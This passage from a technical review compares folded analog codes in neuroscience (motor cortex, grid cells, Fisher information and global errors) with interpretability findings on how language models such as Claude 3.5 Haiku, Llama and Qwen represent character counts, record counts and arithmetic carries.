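Blanco Malerba and colleagues also fitted their model to Lalazar and colleagues' recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. The animals held a hand still at 27 positions, arranged in a three-by-three-by-three grid inside a 40 cm cube. Since the stimulus, hand position, has three coordinates, the population's responses form a three-dimensional sheet instead of a curve. Blanco Malerba and colleagues adjusted only the tuning width of the model's sensory neurons, so that the irregularity of the model's responses varied across neurons as it did in the recordings. They set each neuron's noise level from the trial-to-trial variation in the recordings.

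Blanco Malerba and colleagues then compared the fitted model with one in which each neuron's rate is a linear function of hand position. When they decoded simulated responses on a much finer grid, linear tuning was better for small populations because irregular tuning caused global errors. Irregular tuning became better at about 40 neurons. At about 100, global errors had disappeared and the root-mean-square error was about 40% lower than with linear tuning. Lalazar and colleagues had estimated that a similar number of neurons controls each muscle in this task.

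The recordings support the irregular tuning and the noise levels, but the global errors come from the simulation and its ideal decoder. The fitted width is about 23, presumably in centimetres, which is more than half the side of the cube. The fitted responses therefore bend only gently across the space the hand can reach, which is weak evidence for a tightly folded code. In *Brain’s efficiency emerges from randomness*, a news item from IOB, an eye research institute in Basel, the senior researcher Rava Azeredo da Silveira goes further and says the strategy "is actually used by the brain". To establish that, researchers would need to show that the animal reads the population accurately enough to benefit from the irregular responses.

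### Large errors and reading time

Estimating a neuron's firing rate takes time because the rest of the brain receives only its spikes, and a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces one every 50 milliseconds on average. If the spikes arrive independently, counting for four times as long quadruples the expected count but only doubles its standard deviation. The SNR therefore grows in proportion to the counting time, and a population that starts below its threshold eventually passes it.

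Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, measured how long it takes to remove global errors. They simulated populations of 600 neurons with random spike counts and the same average firing rate. Some populations had only single-peaked tuning curves, and others contained groups of neurons with different periods. For each population, they lengthened the reading time until the mean squared error of a maximum-likelihood decoder fell below twice the Cramér–Rao bound. Since the bound covers only local errors, they took this as the time needed to remove global ones.

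Suppose one group of neurons has responses that repeat every 0.5 and another has responses that repeat every 0.35, on a stimulus range of 1. Each group alone leaves several candidate values, so the decoder looks for the pair, one from each group, that agrees best. The candidates one period away from the true value in the same direction are only 0.15 apart. If noise makes the two estimates near the true value differ by more than half of this, 0.075, this false pair agrees better and the decoder makes a large error.

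Let $\delta^*$ be the largest harmless disagreement, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the Fisher information that each group provides per unit of time. To keep the probability of a large error below 1 in 10,000, the reading time has to satisfy

$$T > \left(\frac{3.9}{\delta^*}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{J_1}+\frac{1}{J_2}\right).$$

Changing the second period from 0.35 to 0.45 lowers $\delta^*$ to 0.025 and makes the required time about 11 times longer. Very different periods can also be a problem, because the group with the shorter period then has many candidates, some of which lie close to false candidates of the other group. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the simulated times.

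In populations with five groups, shorter periods gave higher Fisher information, but large errors generally took longer to remove. Removing them took longer for stimuli with two coordinates than for stimuli with one, and longer still when there was background firing unrelated to the stimulus. With a two-coordinate stimulus and just 2 background spikes per second, only two populations removed the large errors in under 40 milliseconds. One was single-peaked, and the other had periods that shrank by only 5% from one group to the next.

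Large errors could remain even when mean squared error was low. In one comparison, the single-peaked population was more accurate for about the first 30 milliseconds. After that, the periodic population had the lower mean squared error but still made occasional errors across much of the stimulus range. Even then, the single-peaked code might be better for an animal that can tolerate many small errors but not one large one. Merhav's separate outage limit also captures this distinction between small and large errors.

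Lenninger and colleagues found a similar difference between two simulated networks of spiking neurons, whose readout does not compute the ML estimate. When the stimulus jumped from 0.25 to 0.75, the network with periodic tuning took longer than the other to switch to the new value. When the stimulus drifted continuously, both networks followed it, but the periodic one made more brief, large errors.

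They argue that this could explain why neurons in early visual areas mostly have single-peaked tuning, since vision has to be fast. An animal's position changes more slowly, so its previous position can help rule out distant candidates, as a coarse second reading would. The periodic tuning of grid cells would then be less of a risk. The explanation is consistent with known tuning, but the work is theory and simulation, and single-peaked tuning could have other causes.

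### What Fisher information leaves out

Many studies of neural codes measure accuracy by Fisher information, which does not account for neighbouring folds. By this measure, the narrowest tuning in the table for 30 neurons would be best, with an error of 0.0009, but its total error is nearly ten times larger. A designer who maximised Fisher information would keep making the curve more irregular long after global errors dominated.

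The problem is most serious when the decoder has few spikes. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, found that codes optimised for Fisher information can have a poor mean squared error when firing is sparse, because Fisher information does not capture non-local errors. *Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats* notes that the Cramér–Rao bound is reached only in the limit of infinitely many cells and infinite reading time, and that the error is typically larger when both are finite. For codes with several periodic scales, *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* (2013) shows that the response on a given trial can produce a larger error than a single-scale code would.

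Non-local errors also occur with single-peaked tuning. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* analyses populations whose single-peaked response ranges have random centres. Even at the range width that minimises the total mean squared error, a small proportion of errors in this analysis are non-local. Non-local errors dominate when the ranges are narrow. This is plausible geometrically, because each stimulus then drives only a few neurons, so a few stray spikes can make the response resemble the one to a distant stimulus.

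A comparison of two codes by Fisher information alone is therefore only safe if both are above their thresholds.

### Looking for such errors in behaviour

In visual short-term memory, some errors cluster far from the true value. *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* describes how, when a person has to remember several items, responses cluster around the correct value and also around the values of the other items. Fisher information can still describe the spread within each cluster, but it does not predict how often a response falls into the wrong one.

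These clusters arise when a person reports a feature of the wrong item, so their position depends on what else was on display. They resemble the errors caused by jumps between folds, but a jump between folds needs only one stimulus, and the code determines the resulting estimate.

An experiment with a single stimulus would avoid confusion between items, but it could identify some codes more easily than others. A periodic code should produce extra errors at particular distances from the true value. In the random networks of Blanco Malerba and colleagues, global errors of all sizes are about equally likely when the stimulus range is circular. A person who occasionally stops paying attention and guesses would produce the same flat distribution, so behaviour alone could not distinguish global errors from guesses. Simultaneous neural recordings could help by showing whether the population's activity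 on those trials had moved close to the point that encodes the reported value.

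## Character-count curves in language models read as analog codes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The input does not specify how many characters each token contains. To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, the model therefore has to compute how many characters are on the current line.

For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this list. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens, giving most weight to those that score highest in a comparison with the current token. A probe is a simple formula, separate from the model, that researchers fit to the residual stream to read out some quantity.

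### Measurements in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, keeps count of the characters in the current line. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens at that character count.

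The 150 averages trace a curve, the count curve. Six principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most, account for 95% of the variance. The curve resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

Two interventions indicate that the model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the subspace that contains it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt that had reached 42 characters of a 50-character line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Changing just the six components was enough to alter the model's prediction of a line break. Such tests matter because a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition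 in Neural Networks*, 2026).

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. $R^2$ is the share of the variance the probe explains, so the SDR is $1/(1-R^2) = 67$, or 18 dB. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, the root-mean-square error would be 5.3 characters. It would be nearer 4 if each line width contributed the same amount of text, because low counts would then be more common. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted logistic probes, which assign a probability to each of the 150 counts. Their root-mean-square error was 5, so the two kinds of probe are about equally accurate.

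The curve also shows ringing. As the difference between their counts grows, the cosine similarity between two averages falls, becomes negative, and then rises again. The responses of the logistic probes show the same pattern, with faint bands on either side of the main band.

### Why the curve has extra dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the extra dimensions to the need for resolution. To distinguish 41 characters from 42, the model has to place the two counts further apart than the noise would move them. If it placed all 150 counts along one ray at that spacing, the largest would need a very long vector, which causes problems elsewhere in the network. A curve in several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all its points have similar lengths. Shannon–Kotelnikov mappings bend a long curve for the same reason, to separate its points within a power limit.

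Normalisation makes the restriction stricter. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard length, which in effect places every point on a sphere. Counts placed along a ray then cover at most half a circle, a length of $\pi$ radii. For 150 counts, this leaves at most 0.021 radii per count on average, however long the original ray was.

The explanation of ringing starts from an ideal arrangement on a closed loop, in which each count resembles its neighbours and is perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions. With only a few, the best approximation keeps only the lowest-frequency Fourier components of the similarity pattern. A Fourier series cut short like this overshoots and oscillates around a sharp peak, which produces the ringing. The account fits Haiku fairly well, since Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance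 than the same number of principal components, which are optimal by definition.

Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled loop with ringing. With more points and a relatively narrower zone of attraction, the loop bends more, "approaching a space-filling curve in the limit". The simulated loop would then resemble Shannon's winding line, but Haiku's curve, which has most of its variance in six components, could be far from that limit.

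### Open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats many of these measurements on models with public weights, using 150-character lines. The typical errors in the table are calculated from $R^2$, assuming all counts are equally common.

| Model | Layer with the best linear probe | $R^2$ | Typical error, characters | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
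| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 16 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 17 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 20 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 22 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 23 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 31 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 35 | 79% |

The curve replicates well in open models, but some of its properties do not. No open model has its best probe in the first two layers, where Haiku's count is already accurate, and their linear readings are at least three times coarser than Haiku's. Their curves also take fewer dimensions to capture. T-Tech finds the cleanest helix in the first three components and usually less regular structure in the next three.

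GPT-2-XL predicts 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicts 64%, so model size does not explain the differences in performance. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to performance. The Gemma-3 models predict 64 to 75% of line breaks correctly, although the probe on one of them explains only half the variance.

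In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) separately probed Llama-3.1-8B on counts from 20 to 150 and reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, also at layer 5. Three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Two rotate as the count rises, while the third increases almost steadily. Erasing these three components made line breaks much less accurate, but erasing three random directions had little or no effect.

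The number of turns matters in a folded code because noise can carry a reading from one turn to a neighbouring one. T-Tech fits one turn per 155 counts to Llama's first two components, so within a line of 150 characters the curve falls just short of a full turn and has no neighbouring turn. Its two ends can come fairly close together in the plane of rotation, but the third component keeps them apart. The open models therefore offer little support for a tightly folded code, even though their curves look like part of one.

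### Matching the parts

Gurnee and colleagues compare their curve with place cells in animal brains and with Fourier series. They do not describe it as a Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping, and neither do Todd and colleagues or T-Tech, so the comparison below is this report's interpretation of their measurements.

| Analog code | Count curve |
|---|---|
| Source number | Characters since the last line break |
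| Transmitter | Attention heads in the early layers |
| Channel point | Position of the activation in the six-component subspace |
| Power limit | Limited length of the activation vector |
| Noise | Scatter among activations with the same count |
| Decoder | A probe, or an attention head in a later layer |

The character-count curve satisfies the definition of a Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping, but so does a straight line, according to Floor and Ramstad. The comparison is therefore informative only if the curve also has the trade-off between stretch and fold spacing.

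The match is closest for the decoder. Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's estimate as the point on the curve nearest to the projected activation, which is Kotel'nikov's rule. A logistic probe can even be an exact decoder. For a received point $\mathbf{y}$,

$$\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{s}(x)\|^2 = \|\mathbf{y}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{s}(x)\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{s}(x).$$

If all points on the curve have the same length, only the last term depends on $x$. With white Gaussian noise and equally common counts, the probability of count $x$ given $\mathbf{y}$ is therefore proportional to $e^{\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{s}(x)/\sigma^2}$. A logistic probe computes these probabilities when its weights for count $x$ are $\mathbf{s}(x)/\sigma^2$. Its most probable count is the ML estimate, and the average count, weighted by its probabilities, is the MMSE estimate.

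Attention heads decode a different quantity, the number of characters left in the line. Some heads in Haiku rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full, and the head then attends to the previous line break. This works at every line width only if a single rotation slides the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues note that most strongly bent curves do not allow this but their Fourier construction does. Vaishampayan and Costa built the same property into their torus curves.

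A single head of this kind is an ambiguous decoder. One of them, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model resolves this ambiguity by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which spaces the values evenly along a two-dimensional curve. The other heads act like a second reading that identifies the fold.

### A toy curve with three harmonics

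A simple curve in six dimensions helps to show how ringing relates to fold spacing. It is a flat-torus curve with three circles of equal radius, which it goes around once, twice and three times:

$$\mathbf{s}(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi x}{150}.$$

Every point lies at distance 1 from the origin. If two counts differ by an angle $\delta$, their similarity is

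$$K(\delta) = \tfrac13(\cos\delta+\cos2\delta+\cos3\delta),$$

and the distance between their points is $\sqrt{2-2K}$.

| Difference in count | Similarity | Distance, in radii |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 20 | −0.08 | 1.47 |
| 31 | −0.44 | 1.70 |
| 53 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 75 | −0.33 | 1.63 |

The similarity falls to −0.44, rises to a second peak of about 0.02 at a difference of 53, and falls again. The curve therefore rings, but ringing does not by itself mean that its folds are close. Points at the second peak are separated by almost the same distance as two perpendicular vectors, 1.41 radii.

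A close fold requires a second peak near 1. The torus curve that winds four times around one circle and five times around another has a second peak of 0.77, so its folds are only 0.68 radii apart. The height of the peak also depends on the choice of origin. Adding a constant coordinate with half the weight of one harmonic to every point of the three-harmonic curve raises its second peak from 0.02 to 0.16 without changing any distance between points.

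The extra harmonics stretch the loop, as expected. It is 13.6 radii long, or 0.090 radii per count, over four times the maximum for a normalised ray.

Fold spacing also has to be compared with the noise. On this loop, the weak-noise error, which leaves out jumps between folds, would typically be 5 characters at $\sigma = 0.45$ radii. The points 53 counts away would then be only $3.1\sigma$ from the correct one, compared with $8\sigma$ in the worked spiral, so jumps would be common and the total error would be well above 5. Only the measured scatter can show whether jumps are likely, because ringing gives no information about the noise level.

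### What a good linear probe implies

The linear probe on Haiku is strong evidence against close folds in the curve. The probe measures position along one fixed direction in the residual stream. If its reading is nearly right on average for every count, the mean points for counts 50 apart are about 50 units apart in that direction. The typical error is about 5 units, but noise would have to shift the reading by 25 units to make a decoder that uses this direction confuse the two counts.

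The toy loop could not support such a probe. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best linear probe on a closed curve reconstructs the source value as a Fourier series up to the curve's highest harmonic. With three harmonics and no noise, that series explains 83% of the variance. A closed curve would need about 40 harmonics to reach 98.5%, because the probe's output has to drop from 150 back to 1 where the ends meet. On an open curve, a single coordinate that rises along half a sine wave from the start of the line to the end is enough to reach that figure.

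Haiku's count curve therefore probably contains a direction that rises fairly steadily, like the third component in Llama. Such a direction works like an extra channel use that carries $x$ unchanged, and it separates counts that might be hard to tell apart from the twisting components alone. However, the probe reads the whole residual stream, so part of this direction could lie outside the six components. Parts of the model that read only the twisting components could still make large errors.

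### What counts as noise

In the channel model, the noise is random, independent of the source, and equally strong in every direction. The scatter of activations around the count curve need not have any of these properties. The same text always produces the same activations in the early layers, so the scatter comes from other properties of the text, such as the current word. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that cover about the same range of counts, 20 to 45, but whose responses depend on the line width. Part of the scatter at a given count is therefore useful information about the line width.

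When noise is stronger in some directions than in others, two folds that are far apart in a very noisy direction may be easier to confuse than two closer folds in a quiet direction. The distance between folds should therefore be measured in units of the noise along each direction. Neither a plot of the curve nor its cosine similarities give this distance.

Some errors arise before the model places the point on the curve. An analog transmitter receives the exact value of $x$, but Haiku has to estimate it. Its early heads count the tokens in the line at about four characters each, then adjust for unusually long or short tokens. If the estimate is three characters too high, the activation lands at the point for that higher count. Stretching the curve cannot reduce this error, because the curve would still encode the wrong count. Further counting can help. Gurnee and colleagues report that a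 second layer of heads raises the $R^2$ of the estimate from 0.93 to 0.97.

An experiment by Todd and colleagues suggests that noise on the curve accounts for little of Llama's error in placing line breaks. They trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. The ideal helix explained 93% of the variance among individual tokens in the three helix coordinates, up from 69%.

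Copying the improved coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. If noise in these coordinates had caused most of the original error, the copying should have removed much of it, so the training must have helped mainly by changing something else. The original model's errors were largest, averaging 32.9 characters, when its context contained only one to three earlier lines. So few lines give little evidence of the line width, so even a perfect character count would not be enough to determine where to break the line.

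### What training rewards

Designers of analog codes usually minimise the mean squared error in estimating the source number, but a language model is trained to give the correct next token a high probability. Misjudging the count by 20 characters may not affect the prediction in the first half of a line, whereas an error of two near the end can make the model wrong about whether the next word fits. The best curve for predicting tokens therefore need not be the one with the lowest squared error.

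Task training can nevertheless produce a count curve. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The curve emerged abruptly, when the model first predicted line breaks accurately. Erasing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve approached its final shape. This supports the idea that the curve forms because predicting line breaks requires the count, though predicting them for a single line width is a much easier task than Haiku's.

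Karkada and colleagues offer a different explanation for rippled curves, based on how often words occur near each other rather than on noise and power. Their theory concerns word embeddings, the vectors that simple models use to represent words. If how often two words occur together depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence, such as the years of history, each principal component of the embeddings is a sine wave. The ripples are the higher harmonics, and their strength depends on how fast the association between words fades with distance.

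When the association extends over a whole closed sequence, the first three harmonics have weights close to 1, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac19$. A loop with these weights still ripples, but the similarity between two of its points falls steadily with their separation, reaching −0.63 when they are opposite each other. So a curve can ripple without ringing, and whether it rings depends on the weights of the harmonics as well as their number.

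The theory may also explain why the open models' curves turn about once per line. For a sequence with two ends, the formula of Karkada and colleagues predicts that the first two components rotate by roughly 230 to 290 degrees over the whole range, whatever its length. The average rotation per character that T-Tech measured adds up to 260 to 290 degrees over 150 characters. The near match between the period and the line length is therefore weak evidence that a model adapts its curve to the line length. But the theory was developed for words, so applying it to a running count is an extrapolation. Experiments with other line lengths, or with different amounts of noise during training, could help distinguish the two explanations.

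### Why the spacing widens

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, with wider ranges at higher counts, so the representation becomes coarser along the line. Low counts are always at least as common as high ones, because every line that reaches its 100th character has passed its 50th. A code that represents common values more precisely would therefore also be coarser at higher counts.

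How much coarser it should become depends on the objective. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) derives the best spacing for numbers on a line of fixed length with constant noise. Maximising the average logarithm of the number of distinguishable levels makes the best stretch proportional to each number's frequency, while minimising squared error makes it proportional to the cube root of the frequency.

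Suppose a count x occurs with frequency proportional to $1/x$. Under the rule of Wu and colleagues, the points are spaced logarithmically, so the typical error at 150 characters is 10 times that at 15. Under the cube-root rule, it is only 2.2 times as large. Errors in the model's own counting could also widen the ranges. If each token added an independent error of similar size, the typical error would grow with the square root of the count and be 3.2 times as large at 150 characters as at 15.

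All three explanations predict widening, so widening alone cannot identify the cause. Wu and colleagues regard their rule as a prediction about an ideal code, and the 17 models they tested on written numbers follow the rule only partly. To choose among the explanations for character counts, researchers would need to know how often each count occurs in the training text and to measure the curve's stretch separately from the scatter around it.

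## Which misread counts are jumps between folds

Language models misread counts for several reasons, and a curve code explains only some of them. A misread count is a jump between folds only if the model placed the activation at the right point on the curve and noise then moved it to another fold.

### Why the average error cannot decide

The logistic probes that Gurnee and colleagues fitted to Claude 3.5 Haiku have a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. All of this could be local spread, with each reading a few characters too high or too low. But it could also be a local spread of 3.3 characters combined with jumps of 53 characters in 0.5% of readings:

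$$3.3^2 + 0.005\times53^2 = 10.9 + 14.0 = 24.9 \approx 5^2 .$$

(The toy loop with three harmonics has its second similarity peak at a difference of 53.) In the second case, jumps cause more than half of the squared error, although only one reading in 200 contains a jump. The median error is lower, at 2.2 characters instead of 3.4. Errors above 25 characters occur once in 200 readings, but with Gaussian local spread alone they would occur less than once in a million.

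$R^2$ cannot separate the two cases either, because it depends on the same mean square. Averaging the readings at each count hides the jumps almost completely, since they would move the average by only a quarter of a character even if they all went in the same direction. Researchers need the distribution of individual errors to detect them.

### A correct reading of the wrong count

Some heads in Haiku attend from each newline to the previous one, which lets the model measure the line between them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these heads sometimes attend to the character pair "@@" instead. Git diffs, which list changes to source code, use this pair as a delimiter, and in them it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline.

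Gurnee and colleagues inserted the pair into ordinary prose without changing the line length. Haiku had predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79, and the insertion disrupted this prediction. They then tried 180 pairs, half of which were doubled characters. Most pairs changed the probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", come from code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

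The illusion also occurs when a prompt asks directly which of two texts is shorter. Haiku then seems to judge the text containing "@@" by the part after the "@@". If that part is longer than the other text, Haiku picks the other text as the shorter.

The most likely explanation is that the model measures from the wrong starting point, so the code accurately represents the wrong number. Wider fold spacing would not prevent this error. Moving the pair along the line would test this explanation. If the measurement starts at the pair, moving the pair by five characters should change the error by about five characters. A jump between folds would produce an error of roughly the same size wherever the pair is.

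### Neighbouring counts that draw together

In Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, the models count records scattered through a long passage instead of characters.

A typical record states a city's audit score, and the surrounding text comes from unrelated essays. Shan and colleagues compared models that answer immediately with models that first list the records they find.

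For the models that answer immediately, they measured how well the activation at the answer separates neighbouring totals from 1 to 10. For each pair of neighbouring totals, they divided the scatter along the line through the two average activations by the distance between those averages. This ratio, noise divided by stretch, is the weak-noise error in counts. The table compares the two highest pairs of totals (8 and 9, 9 and 10) with the two lowest (1 and 2, 2 and 3), in passages of about 10,000 tokens.

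| Change from the lowest to the highest totals | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter relative to distance | 7.9 times | 8.6 times |
| Distance between averages | 0.057 times | 0.106 times |
| Scatter | 0.65 times | 1.25 times |

(The rows do not combine exactly because each one averages over the pairs separately.) The scatter changed little, but the distance between neighbouring averages shrank to about a tenth or less. The higher totals are therefore hard to tell apart mainly because the curve is stretched much less there. This should produce many small errors, since the totals being confused are neighbours.

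The way attention works may explain this. A head returns a weighted average of what it attends to, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose each record receives as much weight as all the other text combined. Then $n$ records together receive $n/(n+1)$ of the total weight. A second record raises that share by 0.17, but a tenth raises it by only 0.009. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) analyses a similar compression in models that count objects in images. It proves that a decoder can withstand every disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ only if neighbouring counts lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. It also notes that other heads can preserve further information about the count.

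Shan and colleagues conjecture that noise accumulates as a model attends to more records. Their measurements fit a loss of stretch better than accumulating noise, because the scatter in Qwen fell. But they call the analysis exploratory, with only ten held-out passages per total, and it does not establish that the models use the measured directions.

Shan and colleagues also tested the activation at the end of each record, which should reflect the number of records so far. In both models, three components explain about 98% of the variance among the average activations for each count. Yet when they assigned each activation to the nearest average, they got the right count only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. The averages can therefore form a smooth curve even when individual readings are very unreliable. In a separate comparison on passages with ten records, the accuracy in Qwen rose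 from 46% to 98% when the model listed the records first.

Their simplest account of the wrong answers adds Gaussian noise to the count $N$ and rounds the result. The standard deviation of the noise is $N\sigma_1$, so the probability of a correct answer is

$$1 - 2Q\!\left(\frac{1}{2N\sigma_1}\right).$$

In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across 12 model groups is 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Setting $\sigma_1 = 0.13$ matches the accuracy with ten records but predicts 80% with three and 15% with twenty, so the real decline is steeper than predicted. The 0% accuracy suggests a consistent bias, such as undercounting, in addition to random spread.

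### The same output for 5 and 17

The closest documented case to a fold collision is Haiku's ambiguous attention head, one of the "boundary heads" that estimate how many characters remain in the line. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the next word and its full stop take up ten characters, so they fit if 17 remain but not if 5 do.

This head's output lies almost on a straight line and varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain. The outputs at 5 and 17 are nearly the same point, so the curve must double back along the line. A reader of this head alone would confuse these two counts even with very little noise.

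The output of one other head in the same layer varies most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and that of another between 5 and 15. Adding their outputs separates 5 from 17, so the collision affects only one part of the code.

Removing those other heads would show whether the collision can cause errors. If it can, the model should start to confuse 5 with 17, while values that don't collide with a distant one should be affected less. Gurnee and colleagues erased the whole two-dimensional subspace that contains the combined output. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The result shows that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't show which values the model would confuse. Removing two heads might have little effect, because Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers.

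Ringing could also cause a large error. When a boundary head compares counts with line widths, the match has secondary peaks at wrong widths. The head exponentiates the scores to get its attention weights, which suppresses the lower peaks. A score 5 units below the best one gets less than 1% of the best one's weight. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model is robust to this interference.

In the probes trained after successive layers, the main similarity peak narrows and the secondary peaks rise from layer 0 to layer 3. A folded curve that gains length in a limited space can change in the same way, as its resolution improves and its folds move closer together. But the noise may also shrink over these layers, so higher secondary peaks do not by themselves make jumps more likely.

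### Small shifts across a digit boundary

A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it needs the carry from columns that it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how this goes wrong in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" for each digit,

$$\Phi = \sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The whole part of $\Phi$ is the carry. For the hundreds digit of $123+392+136$, the columns to the right sum to 14 and 11, so $\Phi = 1.4+0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1.

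Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then drops the fractional part. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the true value, the probability of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The predicted error rate is high near whole numbers and low between them, so its graph resembles a row of bathtubs. The measured rates follow this pattern, and the best fit has $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and an $R^2$ of 0.80. The fitted noise rises to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five. The formula then gives these error rates:

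| Distance of $\Phi$ from the nearest whole number | Three addends | Four addends | Five addends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.003% | 4.6% |
| Average over all distances | 4% | 10% | 20% |

The fit predicts where errors occur better than how often they occur. For three random addends, it predicts that 4% of digits are wrong, which would leave over 60% of complete sums correct. In the tests, the model got 13.7% of digits wrong and 28% of complete sums right. The gap may arise because the noise varies between columns, or because large errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

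A digit boundary differs from a fold because the values on either side of it are close. Carry potentials of 0.99 and 1.01 differ by 0.02, and their activations are also close. A small error in the estimate becomes a wrong digit only when the model drops the fractional part. After a jump between folds, the estimate itself would be far from the true value.

In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The seventh digit should have been 8, and the carry potential was only 0.101 below the value that would have made it 9. The error was 101,000 because the model also wrote zeros after the 9. If the later digits had been correct, the same slip would have produced an error of 1,000,000. The size of the error depends on the digit's place, as it does when a digital code misreads a leading digit.

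In the analysis of error types, 657 of 705 wrong digits were off by one. Wen and colleagues find that the digits form a sequence in activation space, with 0 and 9 far apart. If the digits formed a closed ring instead, 0 and 9 would be neighbours, and a small shift could turn one into the other without any carry. A minority of errors seem to come from a misread column instead of a misread carry. The activations for these errors scatter over more distant regions and follow no single path, so some of the errors could be jumps between folds, but no evidence yet shows that they are.

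Wen and colleagues also used the model's own activations to correct its answers. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another reads the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential can explain the digit that the model wrote, the method replaces it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It repaired 30% of the wrong digits and preserved 98% of the correct ones. (These two rates imply 88.8% correct digits, so the published figures do not quite agree.)

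Without the 0.1 tolerance, the method corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made 6% of the correct ones wrong. In that version, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%. The carry estimate is therefore the main weakness, as assumed in the noise model.

### Peaks in the answers without jumps in the count

Wrong answers can cluster around particular numbers even when the model still has the correct count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. In one test condition, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time with ten items but only 5% of the time with eleven. It often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. OLMo 2-32B often answered with one of a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were almost always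 too low.

Most of the errors in these clusters seem to arise when the model turns its count into an answer. When the answer was wrong, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% after shuffling the labels. If the activation had jumped to another count's part of the curve, a probe that reads position on the curve should have returned the wrong count too. Judged by the answers alone, these clusters could look like readings from other folds.

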